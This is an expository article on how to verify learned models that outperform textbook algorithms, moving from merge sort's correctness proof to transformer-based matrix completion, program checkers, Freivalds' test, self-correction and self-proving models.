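# Verifying Learned Models That Outperform Textbook Algorithms

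## What a textbook algorithm guarantees and a trained model does not

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns an input into an output. It might sort a jumbled list or turn today's weather measurements into tomorrow's forecast. Verification means establishing that the output is right. For most of the history of computing, people published algorithms with an argument for why they work. Here, a textbook algorithm means a published procedure that a person can read, with a known guarantee or at least a well-understood rationale.

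Neural networks now outperform textbook algorithms on some problems. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program sets the weights from examples, and the result is a learned model. One learned model fills in the missing entries of a table (a problem known as matrix completion) more accurately than the standard method, and others forecast the weather. AI systems have also written ordinary programs that run faster than human-written ones, including sorting routines and SAT solvers. A SAT solver decides whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula.

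The argument that the textbook algorithm is correct does not apply to the new model. People also often checked new methods against the textbook algorithm.

### Merge sort

John von Neumann devised merge sort in 1945. The algorithm splits a list into two halves, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the results by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. It stops splitting when a list has one item, since that list is already sorted. For example, it splits [5, 2, 9, 2] into [5, 2] and [9, 2], sorts these into [2, 5] and [2, 9], and merges them into [2, 2, 5, 9].

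To call that output correct, one needs a specification, meaning an exact statement of what counts as a correct output for a given input. Requiring only that the output be in increasing order is not enough, because a program that always returned an empty list would pass. *Functional Data Structures with Isabelle/HOL* (Nipkow, 2024), a lecture course on programs with computer-checked proofs, adds the condition that the output and input contain the same set of values. But a set ignores repetition, so 2, 5, 9 would still pass as the sorted version of 5, 2, 9, 2. The final specification therefore requires that the output be in order and contain every value exactly as often as the input does. For a list of numbers, only one output meets both conditions, because the smallest value has to come first, then the smallest of the rest, and so on. If two sorting programs disagree, at least one of them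 has violated the specification, and checking their outputs shows which.

Merge sort also has a proof that covers every input, without testing any lists. *Merge Sort and Recurrence Forms*, teaching material from the University of British Columbia, uses induction on the total number of items to prove that merging two sorted halves produces a sorted list. If either half is empty, the other half is the answer. Otherwise, the smaller of the two front items is the smallest overall. The algorithm puts that item first and merges the rest, which the induction already shows will be sorted because there is one fewer item. Adding the smallest item to the front keeps the list sorted. The same kind of induction then proves that the whole sort is correct.

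The running time has a bound of the same kind. Sorting a list of *n* = 2^*k* items takes *k* levels of merging, each with fewer than *n* comparisons, so the total is below *n* × *k*. For 1,024 numbers, that means fewer than 10,240 comparisons, whatever order they start in. This is a worst-case guarantee, which holds for every allowed input. An average-case guarantee describes expected performance over inputs drawn from a specified distribution, and the two can differ greatly. Quicksort picks one item (the pivot), separates the smaller items from the larger ones, and sorts each group in the same way. If the pivot is always the first item, quicksort needs about 11,300 comparisons on average for 1,024 different numbers in random order, but 523,776 if the numbers are already sorted.

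Finally, a person can follow the steps with pencil and paper and say what each one is for. That helps when something goes wrong, which can happen even to a proven algorithm, because a proof rests on assumptions that may not hold on a real computer. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a bug in a binary search (a method for finding an item in a sorted list) that the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested in a well-known book. The bug went unnoticed for two decades. The program found the midpoint of a range by adding its two ends and halving the sum. If the sum exceeds 2,147,483,647, the largest value a standard 32-bit integer can hold, it wraps round to a negative number. This happens only in lists of about a billion items or more, and Bloch warned that the same fault affects merge sort. The repair took one line, though the first version of that line for C turned out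 not to be guaranteed to work either. Still, a person could find the broken assumption by reading the code and fix it without changing anything else.

### What training produces

Write *f_w*(*x*) for the output of a network with weights *w* on input *x*. Training starts from a sample of *m* inputs *x_i* with desired outputs *y_i*, and a loss function ℓ that measures how far an output lies from the desired one. The training program adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to lower the average

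(1/*m*) × Σ ℓ(*f_w*(*x_i*), *y_i*).

What comes out is a set of weights for which this average is low. That is a fact about a sample, and about the sample as a whole. A low average over a million examples is compatible with hopeless answers on a thousand of them, and by itself it implies nothing about an input outside the sample. (Statistics can say something about new inputs from the same source, with conditions attached.)

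A network trained to sort must meet the same specification as merge sort, and anyone can check an output against it. Its running time is often more predictable than a textbook algorithm's, since many networks perform the same operations on every input. The network lacks a proof and a rationale, however. A reader can print every weight and intermediate number, but nobody chose the weights for a stated reason, so there is no step where the reader could find an error like the one in Bentley's midpoint calculation.

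### What it means to beat an algorithm

"Beats the standard method" can mean at least three things, and they differ in how much they leave open about correctness.

"Outperform" may mean that the new program is faster. Speed is harmless as long as the program meets the same specification, but a timing result is no evidence that it does. A program that returns its input unchanged would beat every correct sorting program in a timing test, even though it doesn't sort.

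Outperforming a textbook algorithm may mean solving more instances within a time limit, which is how people usually compare SAT solvers. The count is meaningful only if someone has checked the answers. A solver that instantly declared every formula unsatisfiable would finish the whole set, but it would be right only about the formulas that are in fact unsatisfiable.

Outperforming may also mean being more accurate on average, and this sense leaves the most in doubt. Suppose a textbook method makes an error of 1.0 on each of 1,000 inputs, while a learned model makes an error of 0.5 on 990 of them and 20 on the other ten. The model's average error is 0.695, about 30% lower, but on ten inputs its error is twenty times the textbook method's. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the ten inputs are. The comparison also requires right answers, which researchers often get by hiding values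 they already know or by waiting to see what happens. Someone using the model on a new problem has no hidden values to check its output against.

### Answers, guides and code

How much doubt remains also depends on what job the learned part does.

In the hardest case, the model takes in numbers and outputs the answer itself, such as a completed table or a forecast, so any error in the model is an error in the result.

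A learned model can instead guide a procedure that has its own proof of correctness. Quicksort, for example, sorts correctly whichever item serves as the pivot, so a network could choose the pivots, and a bad choice would only slow the sort. The proof of correctness holds whatever the network chooses, though a bound on the running time may not. The model may decide the order in which the procedure tries things, but it must not discard possibilities that the proof relies on. A search that skips branches because a network rates them unpromising can miss the only solution.

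The remaining case is a program written by an AI system. It is ordinary source code that runs without a neural network, so every tool for checking human code applies to it, including proof. Being able to read the code helps but does not establish that it is correct. Thousands of lines of unfamiliar, heavily optimised code are readable in principle but hard to check in practice, and even Bentley's binary search, a few lines written by an expert for other people to read, contained a bug.

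### The test oracle problem

Without a proof, people rely on testing, which needs a source of right answers that software engineers call a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard survey, defines an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects observed behaviour, possibly for only some cases. It compares oracles with an ideal "ground truth" oracle that is always right but that nobody has outside trivial cases. An oracle is sound if it accepts only behaviour that the ground truth accepts, and complete if it accepts all such behaviour. Soundness matters more for verification because accepting a bad answer defeats the purpose, whereas rejecting a good one only wastes effort.

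For some problems, checking an answer takes little computation. Finding out from scratch that 8,051 is not prime takes some trial division, but a program that also reports the factors 83 and 97 has supplied a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple program, called a checker, confirm the answer. The checker multiplies the two factors and compares the product with 8,051, so the check is valid however the factors were found.

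Many problems have no oracle that can quickly check whether an answer is right. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker wrote about programs she called non-testable, which people write "in order to determine the answer in the first place". Lacking a quick oracle causes practical difficulties even in routine work. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) compares two ways of building a collection of deliberately wrong answers. One altered right answers by a fixed rule, so that a program could check every item, and the other asked a large language model (LLM) to write fluent but incorrect answers. Mechanical checks instantly caught a class of fault in the first design that took four rounds of robustness checking and a manual read to find in the second.

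The usual way round the problem is to compare the program's output with a reference, a trusted source of right answers. Barr and colleagues describe one such reference, the pseudo-oracle introduced by Davis and Weyuker, which is a second program produced independently for the same task. The test passes when the two outputs match. An earlier version of the same software or a textbook algorithm can also serve as the reference. This works well when the reference is exact. For instance, *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) scores a language model's answers about a decision problem against values from a model checker, which computes them exactly, so the language model is wrong wherever the two differ.

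It breaks down when the program under test is better than the reference. Suppose each input has one right answer, the reference is wrong on a fraction *a* of inputs, and the new model is wrong on a fraction *b*. The rate *d* at which they disagree then satisfies

|*a* − *b*| ≤ *d* ≤ *a* + *b*,

and that is all one can infer. A tester who sees 5% disagreement may be looking at a flawless model and a reference that errs on 5% of inputs, or at the exact reverse. Worse, every input on which the model corrects the reference enters the test log as a failure.

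Agreement between two programs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both may be wrong in the same way. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) keeps a generated test only if every program in a panel of previously accepted programs produces the expected output, but it does not treat unanimity as proof that the output is correct, because the programs may share defects. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) rank references by independence, with a separately developed program at the top and several programs from one language model at the bottom. They present this ranking as a conceptual claim, without measured error rates. Their review covers 83 studies in which a language model helps decide whether software behaves correctly, and in just over half of them the verdict rests on no specification. They suggest asking what one would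 point to in defending such a verdict. For merge sort, the answer is two conditions and a proof, but for a learned model that has overtaken its reference, the answer is often unclear.

### Three questions for an overseer

Someone who has to decide whether to rely on a learned model (an overseer) may want to know whether a particular answer is right, how often the model is right, or which inputs it gets wrong. Merge sort's correctness proof answers all three questions because it shows that the algorithm sorts every input correctly. Without such a proof, a method that answers one of these questions may be useless for another.

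A learned model might sort lists of eight whole numbers correctly except that it returns each repeated value only once. A checker catches this fault immediately in any single list by counting the values, but the user still has to get a correct answer elsewhere.

The model gets every list with a repetition wrong, so how often it fails depends on where the lists come from. If the numbers are random draws from one to a million, about three lists in 100,000 contain a repetition, and a test on 10,000 lists would find no failures about three times in four. If they are ages between 0 and 99, with every age equally likely, a quarter of the lists contain a repetition. A model tested on the first kind of list and used on the second would therefore fail far more often than it did in testing. This difference between the inputs used for testing and those met in use is called distribution shift.

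A model's failure region is the set of inputs on which its error exceeds a stated tolerance. For this model, it is the lists with a repeated value. Neither error rate identifies the region, and a checker shows it only one rejected list at a time. The failure region is the most useful thing to know about this model, because an overseer can then send lists with repeated values to merge sort and leave the rest to the model.

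## Matrix completion: a network that beats the standard method

Matrix completion is the problem of filling in the missing entries of a table of numbers. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, give film ratings as an example: each row is a viewer, each column is a film, and most viewers have rated only a few films. Without some assumption about the table, the missing entries could be anything. The usual assumption is low rank, which means that a few numbers per row and per column account for the whole table. An *n* by *n* matrix *M* of rank *r* has the form *M* = *UV*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* have *n* rows but only *r* columns, so that

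*M_ij* = *U_i1* *V_j1* + … + *U_ir* *V_jr*.

One of these terms might be how much viewer *i* likes comedy multiplied by how funny film *j* is.

The natural approach is to look for the matrix of lowest rank that agrees with the observed entries, but every known exact algorithm for this takes impractically long. Nuclear norm minimization replaces the rank with something easier to minimize. Every matrix has singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, which measure how strongly it stretches space in different directions, and its rank is the number of them that are not zero. The nuclear norm is their sum, and the method is to

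minimize ‖*X*‖\* = σ₁(*X*) + … + σₙ(*X*), subject to *X_ij* = *M_ij* for every observed entry.

This problem is convex, so it has no false minima to get stuck in, and standard software solves it efficiently.

Candès and Recht proved that the answer is often exactly right. Suppose that *M* has rank *r* and points in random directions, and that *m* of its entries, chosen at random, are visible. Then there are constants *C* and *c* such that, if

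*m* ≥ *C* *n*^(5/4) *r* log *n*,

the minimizer is unique and equals *M* with probability at least 1 − *c*/*n*³. The randomness matters because no method can recover every low-rank matrix. A matrix with a single 1 among zeros has rank 1, and someone shown a random 90% of its entries will see nothing but zeros one time in ten.

### What the theorem guarantees for a 7 by 7 matrix

The network described below completes 7 by 7 matrices of rank 2 with about 34 of their 49 entries visible. For matrices of that size and rank, the condition becomes *m* ≥ 44.3*C*. The theorem gives no value for *C*, so we can't use it to conclude that 34 entries, or even 48, are enough. It also gives no value for *c*, and the probability bound 1 − *c*/343 guarantees nothing if *c* is 343 or more.

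Recht (2009), in *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion*, proved a sharper version with explicit constants. For a square matrix it requires

*m* ≥ 64 μ*nr*β log²(2*n*),

where β is greater than 1 and μ is at least 1, and larger if the matrix concentrates its content in a few rows or columns. Even in the most favourable case, that comes to more than 6,200 entries out of 49. For rank 2, the requirement falls below the number of entries that exist only when the matrix has more than 13,000 rows and columns.

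The textbook algorithm therefore has no useful guarantee at this size, so a network that outperforms it here has not outperformed a guarantee. The method may still work on small matrices. Candès and Recht found that it worked well on matrices with 40 and 50 rows, and suspected that their conditions were conservative. There is also a minimum number of visible entries that any method needs. A matrix of rank *r* depends on 2*nr* − *r*² free numbers, which is 24 here. *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (Candès and Tao, 2009) points out that with fewer visible entries than that, infinitely many matrices can fit.

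### The network

In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a version of BERT, a network designed to fill in missing words, to fill in missing numbers instead. BERT is a transformer, a network that keeps a list of numbers for each position in its input and updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads bring information to each position from other positions, with weights that depend on the input. The trained version had four layers with eight heads each.

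The training matrices were products *UV*ᵀ with the entries of *U* and *V* drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The researchers hid each entry with probability 0.3 and rounded the rest to two decimals. They trained the network for 50,000 steps, with 256 new matrices at each step. The loss was the mean squared error over all 49 entries.

Early in training, the network copied the visible entries and predicted 0 for the missing ones. When the researchers replaced the marker for a missing entry with the number 0.44, the network returned roughly 0.44. Forcing every attention head to attend equally to all positions did not change its error. Near step 15,000, the loss dropped sharply, although the training procedure had not changed. The mean squared error on missing entries was 0.2236 before the drop and 0.0128 at the end of training. In the trained network, forcing the heads to attend equally raised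 this error to 0.2183, so nearly all of the improvement depends on attention.

The researchers compared the network with nuclear norm minimization, both in the form above and in a variant that allows small errors on the visible entries. At its best setting, the variant had an error of 0.0405 on missing entries, about three times the network's. The network's completions also had a larger nuclear norm, so the network had not simply learned the textbook algorithm, which by definition returns the completion with the smallest nuclear norm.

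Some of the heads have recognisable roles. Row heads attend to entries in the same row as the one being filled in, column heads do the same for columns, and copying heads in the last layer attend to the position itself. With entries hidden in a fixed pattern, nine heads attended only to visible entries. Disabling those nine raised the error on missing entries from 0.0142 to 0.1885.

This shows where the network gets its information, but any completion method has to use the rows and columns. What the network computes from them remains unexplained. Gopalani and colleagues looked for the matrix's singular vectors (the directions associated with its singular values) in the network's internal state and could not conclusively find them. They left a mathematical description of the algorithm to future work. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues have since extracted an explicit algorithm from a simpler kind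 of transformer, trained to fill in one missing block of a matrix (*Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, 2025).

### How much "beats" means here

The network is more accurate than the textbook algorithm on these matrices, but it is not exact. Each entry is the sum of two products, each with variance 1/9, so its variance is about 0.22, which is also the mean squared error from always answering 0. The network's mean squared error is about 6% of that, so it is typically off by 0.11 on entries whose typical size is 0.47.

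The network also had an advantage because it was trained only on 7 by 7, rank-2 matrices from one distribution, whereas nuclear norm minimization starts with no information about the rank or the distribution. On matrices with other ranks or numbers of rows, the two methods performed about equally, and changing the number of columns hurt the network's performance.

The network did worse relative to the size of the entries when the distribution changed. With factors from a Laplace distribution of scale 0.25, the error over all entries was about 0.002, half its level in training, but the entries were also much smaller, with a variance of about 0.03. If 30% of the entries were hidden as before, the error on them was about a fifth of their variance, more than three times the ratio in training.

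Nuclear norm minimization is also not the strongest baseline (weak baselines are a familiar problem in machine learning for physics too). *Harmonic Mean Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Low-Rank Matrix Recovery* (2017) notes that nuclear norm minimization needs many more entries than some non-convex methods. The method in *Rank 2r iterative least squares* (Bauch, Nadler and Zilber, 2020) takes the rank as an input, as a fair baseline here should, and in their experiments it recovered matrices from close to the minimum possible number of entries. Gopalani and colleagues did not test their network against such methods, and they say they are not proposing it as a replacement for existing solvers.

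Later networks do compete on real data. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) presents MatrixFormer, a transformer with 78 million weights trained only on synthetic matrices. On film ratings it roughly ties with the best specialized methods, with an error of 0.8666 against 0.8621 on one Netflix dataset. On three benchmarks for estimating the effects of policies, it had the lowest error of the methods compared. The paper does not claim that MatrixFormer is better everywhere. Its internal state is also easier to read. On synthetic low-rank matrices, a linear formula recovers the row factors *U* from that state almost perfectly when the rank is small relative to the matrix.

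In the policy benchmarks, a reference is hard to find because the missing entries are what would have happened without the policy, which nobody can observe. Saha and colleagues therefore used placebo tests, in which the true effect is zero by design.

### When the network and the reference disagree

On a real table, where nobody knows the missing entries, the obvious test is to run the textbook algorithm and compare. Suppose that a matrix has rank 2 and that all but one of the entries in a 3 by 3 block are visible:

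| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | *x* |

If the block is the whole matrix, nuclear norm minimization fills in *x* = 1, which gives a nuclear norm of about 3.83. Suppose a network fills in *x* = 2, which gives a nuclear norm of 4. Anyone using the textbook algorithm as the reference would count the network's answer as an error.

The network is right. In a matrix of rank 2, every 3 by 3 determinant is zero. The determinant of this block is *x* − 2, so *x* must be 2, which makes the third row the sum of the first two. The reference returned a matrix of rank 3 because the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm does not always have the lowest rank. This also shows how a network's output can have a larger nuclear norm than the reference's and a lower error.

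As with any fallible reference, the disagreement alone could not have shown which answer was wrong. It took the determinant to do that.

### When the determinant check works

The determinant check works without a reference or trust in the network, but it requires a known rank and a suitable set of visible entries. For rank *r*, the simplest such set is a block of *r* + 1 rows and *r* + 1 columns in which only the entry being checked is missing. In a 7 by 7 matrix with 30% of its entries hidden, a missing entry belongs to 13 such blocks on average.

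Some blocks are useless for finding the missing entry *x*. For example, the block with rows (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (1, 1, *x*) has determinant zero for every value of *x*. A block close to this is nearly as bad, because it magnifies small errors such as rounding. Candès and Recht warn that the corresponding formula is fragile to noise.

Sometimes the visible entries do not determine a missing one. Király, Theran and Tomioka (2012), in *The Algebraic Combinatorial Approach for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, proved that whether they do depends only on the matrix's rank and on which positions are visible, not on the numbers in them, except for special matrices that random sampling produces with probability zero. They also gave an algorithm that decides, before any missing entries are filled in, whether a missing entry has only finitely many possible values, and a further test that can certify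 that it has just one.

Hidden entries in a row or column with fewer than *r* visible entries cannot be recovered. In the 7 by 7 experiment, these are about 2% of the hidden entries, and answering 0 for all of them would add only about 0.005 to the average error. They therefore cannot account for all of the network's average error of 0.0128, though rounding and other unlucky patterns of visible entries may explain some of the rest.

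An overseer can therefore check a whole completion in two steps. The first is to confirm that the completion keeps the visible entries and that all 1,225 of its 3 by 3 determinants are zero, up to rounding. Other rank-2 completions could also pass this test, so the second step is to confirm from the positions of the visible entries that no others exist. However, a determinant that can check a missing entry can also be solved for that entry, so the network is largely unnecessary on clean rank-2 data. A network is more useful on film ratings, where the rank is only approximately low, but a nonzero determinant no longer proves that an answer is wrong.

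### Learning addition from too few examples

*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied a different way for a network to outperform matrix completion. In an addition table, the entry in row *i* and column *j* is *i* + *j*. This table has rank 2, so learning to add from examples amounts to completing a rank-2 matrix. For numbers below 100, the table has 10,000 entries. A small transformer and a rank-2 completion algorithm both became almost perfect at about 1,500 examples, which might suggest that they were doing the same thing.

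The transformers were not simply doing matrix completion. Lee and colleagues left 500 of the numbers with up to three digits out of the training examples entirely. Each excluded number leaves an empty row and column in the matrix, which a completion algorithm cannot recover. A transformer trained to write the last digit of the answer first still scored 100% on sums involving these numbers.

It could also learn from too few examples. A rank-2 table for the numbers 0 to 999 has 3,996 free numbers, but a transformer reached 100% accuracy with 2,000 examples when these also spelled out the digit sums and carries. (Such examples contain more information than the bare sums, so the comparison is not quite even.)

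None of this contradicts the theorems. Their limits apply to methods that assume only that the table has rank 2, while the transformer reads each number as a string of digits and can reuse what it learns about a digit in other rows. An overseer therefore cannot dismiss a learned model's answer just because the textbook method could not have found it.

Ordinary arithmetic is enough to check the transformer's addition, and it also shows where the method fails. When no number in the training examples ended in 5, accuracy on sums with a 5 in that position fell to 66%. The models also did badly on numbers of lengths missing from the training examples.

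## Checking an answer without repeating the computation

The determinant test confirms a completed matrix without completing it a second time. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, turned this kind of shortcut into a general definition. Suppose that someone has a program *P* for computing a function *f*. A program checker for *f* takes an input *x* and a confidence level *k*. It can run *P* on *x* and on other inputs, but it cannot look inside *P*. It must satisfy two conditions:

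- If *P* is right on every input, the checker accepts with probability at least 1 − 2^(−*k*).
- If *P*(*x*) is wrong, the checker rejects with probability at least 1 − 2^(−*k*).

If *P* is right on *x* but wrong elsewhere, the checker may give either verdict. The probabilities come from the checker's own random choices, not from any assumption about the inputs. The second condition therefore holds in the worst case for every faulty *P*, including a neural network that nobody understands.

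The checker must also take much less time than *P*, not counting its calls to *P*. Otherwise it could compute *f* again, taking as long as *P* and perhaps repeating the same bug.

### Sorting, certificates and graphs

To check a sorting program's output against the specification, the checker goes through it once to confirm that the items are in order, then confirms that it is a rearrangement of the input. A quick way to confirm the rearrangement is to pick a random number *z*, multiply together (*z* − *a*) for every item *a* in the input, and do the same for the output. Rearranging the items does not change the product, so different products mean the output is wrong. If the input is [5, 2, 9, 2] and a faulty program returns [2, 5, 9, 9], then *z* = 10 gives 5 × 8 × 1 × 8 = 320 for the input and 8 × 5 × 1 × 1 = 40 for the output.

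The check can miss an error for some values of *z*, but if two lists of *n* items are not rearrangements of each other, at most *n* − 1 values of *z* give them the same product. If the checker works modulo a prime near 2^61 and picks *z* at random from the whole range, it misses an error in a list of a million items with probability below one in a trillion. Deavours implemented a probabilistic checker for sorting that uses random hash functions for a similar purpose.

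For 1,024 items, this check takes 1,023 comparisons and about 2,000 multiplications. Merge sort needs at most 10,240 comparisons, so the checker saves little time. But it is much simpler than a heavily optimised sorting program, and the same checker works for every such program.

A program can make checking easier still by supplying a certificate. A sorting program could list where each output item stood in the input, which for [2, 2, 5, 9] would be positions 2, 4, 1 and 3. The checker then needs no random numbers. Kratsch, McConnell, Mehlhorn and Spinrad introduced the name "certifying algorithm" in 2003 for a program that returns a certificate with every answer. Mehlhorn's lecture slides, *Certifying Algorithms*, motivate the idea with a small optimisation problem that Mathematica 4.2, a commercial mathematics system, failed to solve.

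The two answers to a yes-or-no question may need different certificates. If a program reports that two colours are enough to colour a map so that neighbouring countries differ, the colouring is the certificate. If it reports that two colours are not enough, it can point to a ring of an odd number of countries, each bordering the next. Certificates for "no" can be much longer than those for "yes", as when a SAT solver has to prove a formula unsatisfiable.

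Without a certificate, a checker can sometimes test a program's answer by running the program again on related inputs. Blum and Kannan's example is graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks of points and links are the same except for the labels on the points. Suppose that *P* reports that graphs *G* and *H* are different. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels, and runs *P* on *G* and the shuffled graph. If *G* and *H* are different, a correct program reports "same" exactly when the checker picked *G*. If they are the same, the shuffled graph doesn't reveal the pick, so *P*'s answer matches it at most half the time. A wrong answer therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

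### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

Rūsiņš Freivalds published one of the best-known checks of this kind in 1977. A program receives two *n* by *n* matrices *A* and *B* and returns a matrix *C*, supposedly their product. The checker draws a vector *r* whose entries are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and tests whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

The brackets let the checker do three matrix-vector multiplications instead of multiplying two matrices. For *n* = 1,000, schoolbook matrix multiplication takes a billion multiplications, while one trial of the test takes at most three million.

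Suppose that *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns a matrix *C* with 51 in place of 50. With *r* = (0, 1), *Br* is (6, 8) and *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50), but *Cr* is (22, 51), so the checker rejects *C*. The vector (1, 1) also exposes the error, but (1, 0) and (0, 0) do not, because they multiply the faulty column by zero.

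Each trial of the test misses any given error with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let *D* = *AB* − *C*, and suppose that its entry *D_jk* is not zero. Fix every entry of *r* except *r_k*. Changing *r_k* from 0 to 1 changes the *j*-th entry of *Dr* by *D_jk*, so that entry can be zero for at most one of the two equally likely choices. The probability that 20 independent trials all miss the error is therefore at most 1/1,048,576.

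The test is powerful because half of all possible checks will catch a single wrong entry. Recomputing one random entry of a 1,000 by 1,000 product would catch it only one time in a million. The guarantee depends on the program fixing *C* before the checker draws *r*, and on exact arithmetic. With rounded decimals, the two sides differ slightly even for a good answer, so the checker needs a tolerance, and errors within that tolerance can pass.

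### Self-correction

When a checker rejects a program's output, the user is left without an answer. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that for some functions the user can recover the right answer from a program that is sometimes wrong. Warmbrand (2003) summarizes their method in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*.

The simplest case is a linear function, which satisfies *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). Take *f*(*x*) = 7*x* modulo 1,000, so that only the last three digits count, and suppose that *P* is wrong on 10 of the 1,000 inputs. One of them is 3, for which *P* always returns 22 instead of 21. Running *P* on 3 again does not help. Instead, the user draws a random *r* and computes

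*P*(*x* + *r*) − *P*(*r*).

With *r* = 500, this is *P*(503) − *P*(500) = 521 − 500 = 21.

Both *x* + *r* and *r* are uniformly random, whatever *x* is, so *P* is wrong on each of them with probability 1%. The difference is therefore wrong with probability at most 2%, even for an *x* on which *P* always fails. Repeating this with new values of *r* and taking the majority answer reduces the error probability to at most 0.12% with three votes and about one in 37 million with eleven, which take 22 runs of *P*. The guarantee no longer holds if *P* is wrong on a quarter of inputs or more, since each vote may then be wrong half the time.

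Self-correction works only if the inputs come from a set in which adding a random element to any fixed element produces a random element, according to UC Riverside's course notes *SelfTestingCorrecting*. Arithmetic modulo 1,000 meets this requirement because sums wrap round. Strings of bits also meet it, with exclusive-or serving as both addition and subtraction. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) formalizes self-correction for bit strings.

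The function itself does not have to be linear. It has to be random self-reducible, which means that its value at any input follows from its values at random inputs. As *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) notes, Blum and colleagues proved that every such function has a self-corrector. Matrix multiplication modulo a prime is an example. For random matrices *R* and *S*,

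*AB* = (*A* + *R*)(*B* + *S*) − (*A* + *R*)*S* − *R*(*B* + *S*) + *RS*,

and each of the four products on the right involves two uniformly random matrices. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) presents Bitween, a tool that looks for rules like this automatically. It runs a program on random values, fits candidate equations to the results and tries to verify the ones that fit. Film ratings and weather forecasts have no known rule of this kind.

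The user also needs evidence that *P* is wrong on only 1% of inputs. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's test draws random pairs and checks whether *P*(*x*) + *P*(*y*) = *P*(*x* + *y*). One pair is not enough, as an example in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare shows. The example function rounds a number to the nearest multiple of 3. It differs from every linear function on at least two thirds of inputs, yet it fails the test on only two ninths of pairs. It would pass on 20 random pairs about 0.7% of the time.

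Even a perfect score does not show which linear function *P* computes. A program that multiplies by 8 instead of 7 passes every time, and self-correction preserves its error. To rule this out, the user has to know at least one right answer, such as *f*(1) = 7.

### Metamorphic testing

The linearity test compares a program's answers with each other instead of with a reference. Software engineers use the same idea more widely under the name metamorphic testing, which Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998. The tester changes the input in a way that should change the answer predictably, then checks whether the answer changes as predicted.

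Matrix completion offers several such relations when the visible entries determine the missing ones. Reordering the rows of the incomplete matrix should reorder the completion's rows in the same way. Transposing the matrix should transpose the completion, and doubling every visible entry should double every missing one. These relations are worth testing because nothing in a transformer's training forces it to satisfy them exactly. If a network fills an entry with 1.9 before the rows are reordered and 2.1 afterwards, at least one of the answers is off by 0.1 or more, but the test does not show which.

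Passing is weaker evidence, because a model can be consistently wrong. A program that fills every missing entry with 0 satisfies all three relations. Nuclear norm minimization also satisfies them on the 3 by 3 block discussed earlier, even though it fills in 1 and the only rank-2 answer is 2. It still fills in 1 after any reordering, and when the block's entries are doubled, it fills in 2 instead of the correct 4.

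Averaging a network's answers over many row orders may improve them, but it lacks the guarantee that self-correction offers. In self-correction, *x* + *r* is independent of *x*, so even a difficult *x* leads to ordinary inputs. A difficult matrix, however, usually stays difficult when its rows are reordered, so the network may make the same mistake on every version.

### Models that prove their answers

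Another option is to train the model itself to supply a certificate. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls such a model self-proving. The paper uses interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a simple checker, the verifier, that an answer is right. The verifier may ask several rounds of questions before deciding.

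People write the verifier by hand and prove it sound. Its soundness error *s* is a number such that, for every input *x*, every wrong answer *y* and every prover whatsoever,

Pr[the verifier accepts *y*] ≤ *s*.

The verifier's soundness guarantee covers provers with unlimited computing power that know exactly how the verifier works. The model's ability to prove its answers is measured only on average, over inputs from a distribution μ. If the verifier accepts a fraction β of the model's answers on these inputs, then at least a fraction β − *s* of all its answers on them are correct, where *s* bounds the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

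Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159 it is 53. The proof consists of two whole numbers, here 1 and −1, and the verifier checks that

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53

and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. The second check shows that 53 is a common divisor. The first shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides 212 and 159 also divides their difference. A prover claiming 51 fails because 51 does not divide 212. One claiming 1 fails because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. This verifier has a soundness error of zero.

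The researchers trained small transformers, with 6.3 million weights, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

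In the reinforcement learning stage, the model generated its own proofs and learned from those that the verifier accepted. This took more than a month on one graphics processor. Training with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes a run and worked better. The steps came from the Euclidean algorithm, the textbook method for finding a GCD, cut off after a fixed number of steps. The models proved answers for some pairs that need more steps than the cutoff, so they had learned to do more than carry out the steps in their training examples.

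A rejection is poor evidence that an answer is wrong. The verifier rejected 4.0% of the best model's answers, but only 1.4% of its answers were incorrect, so about two thirds of the rejected answers were right. For the model trained on proofs without intermediate steps, 97% of the rejected answers were right.

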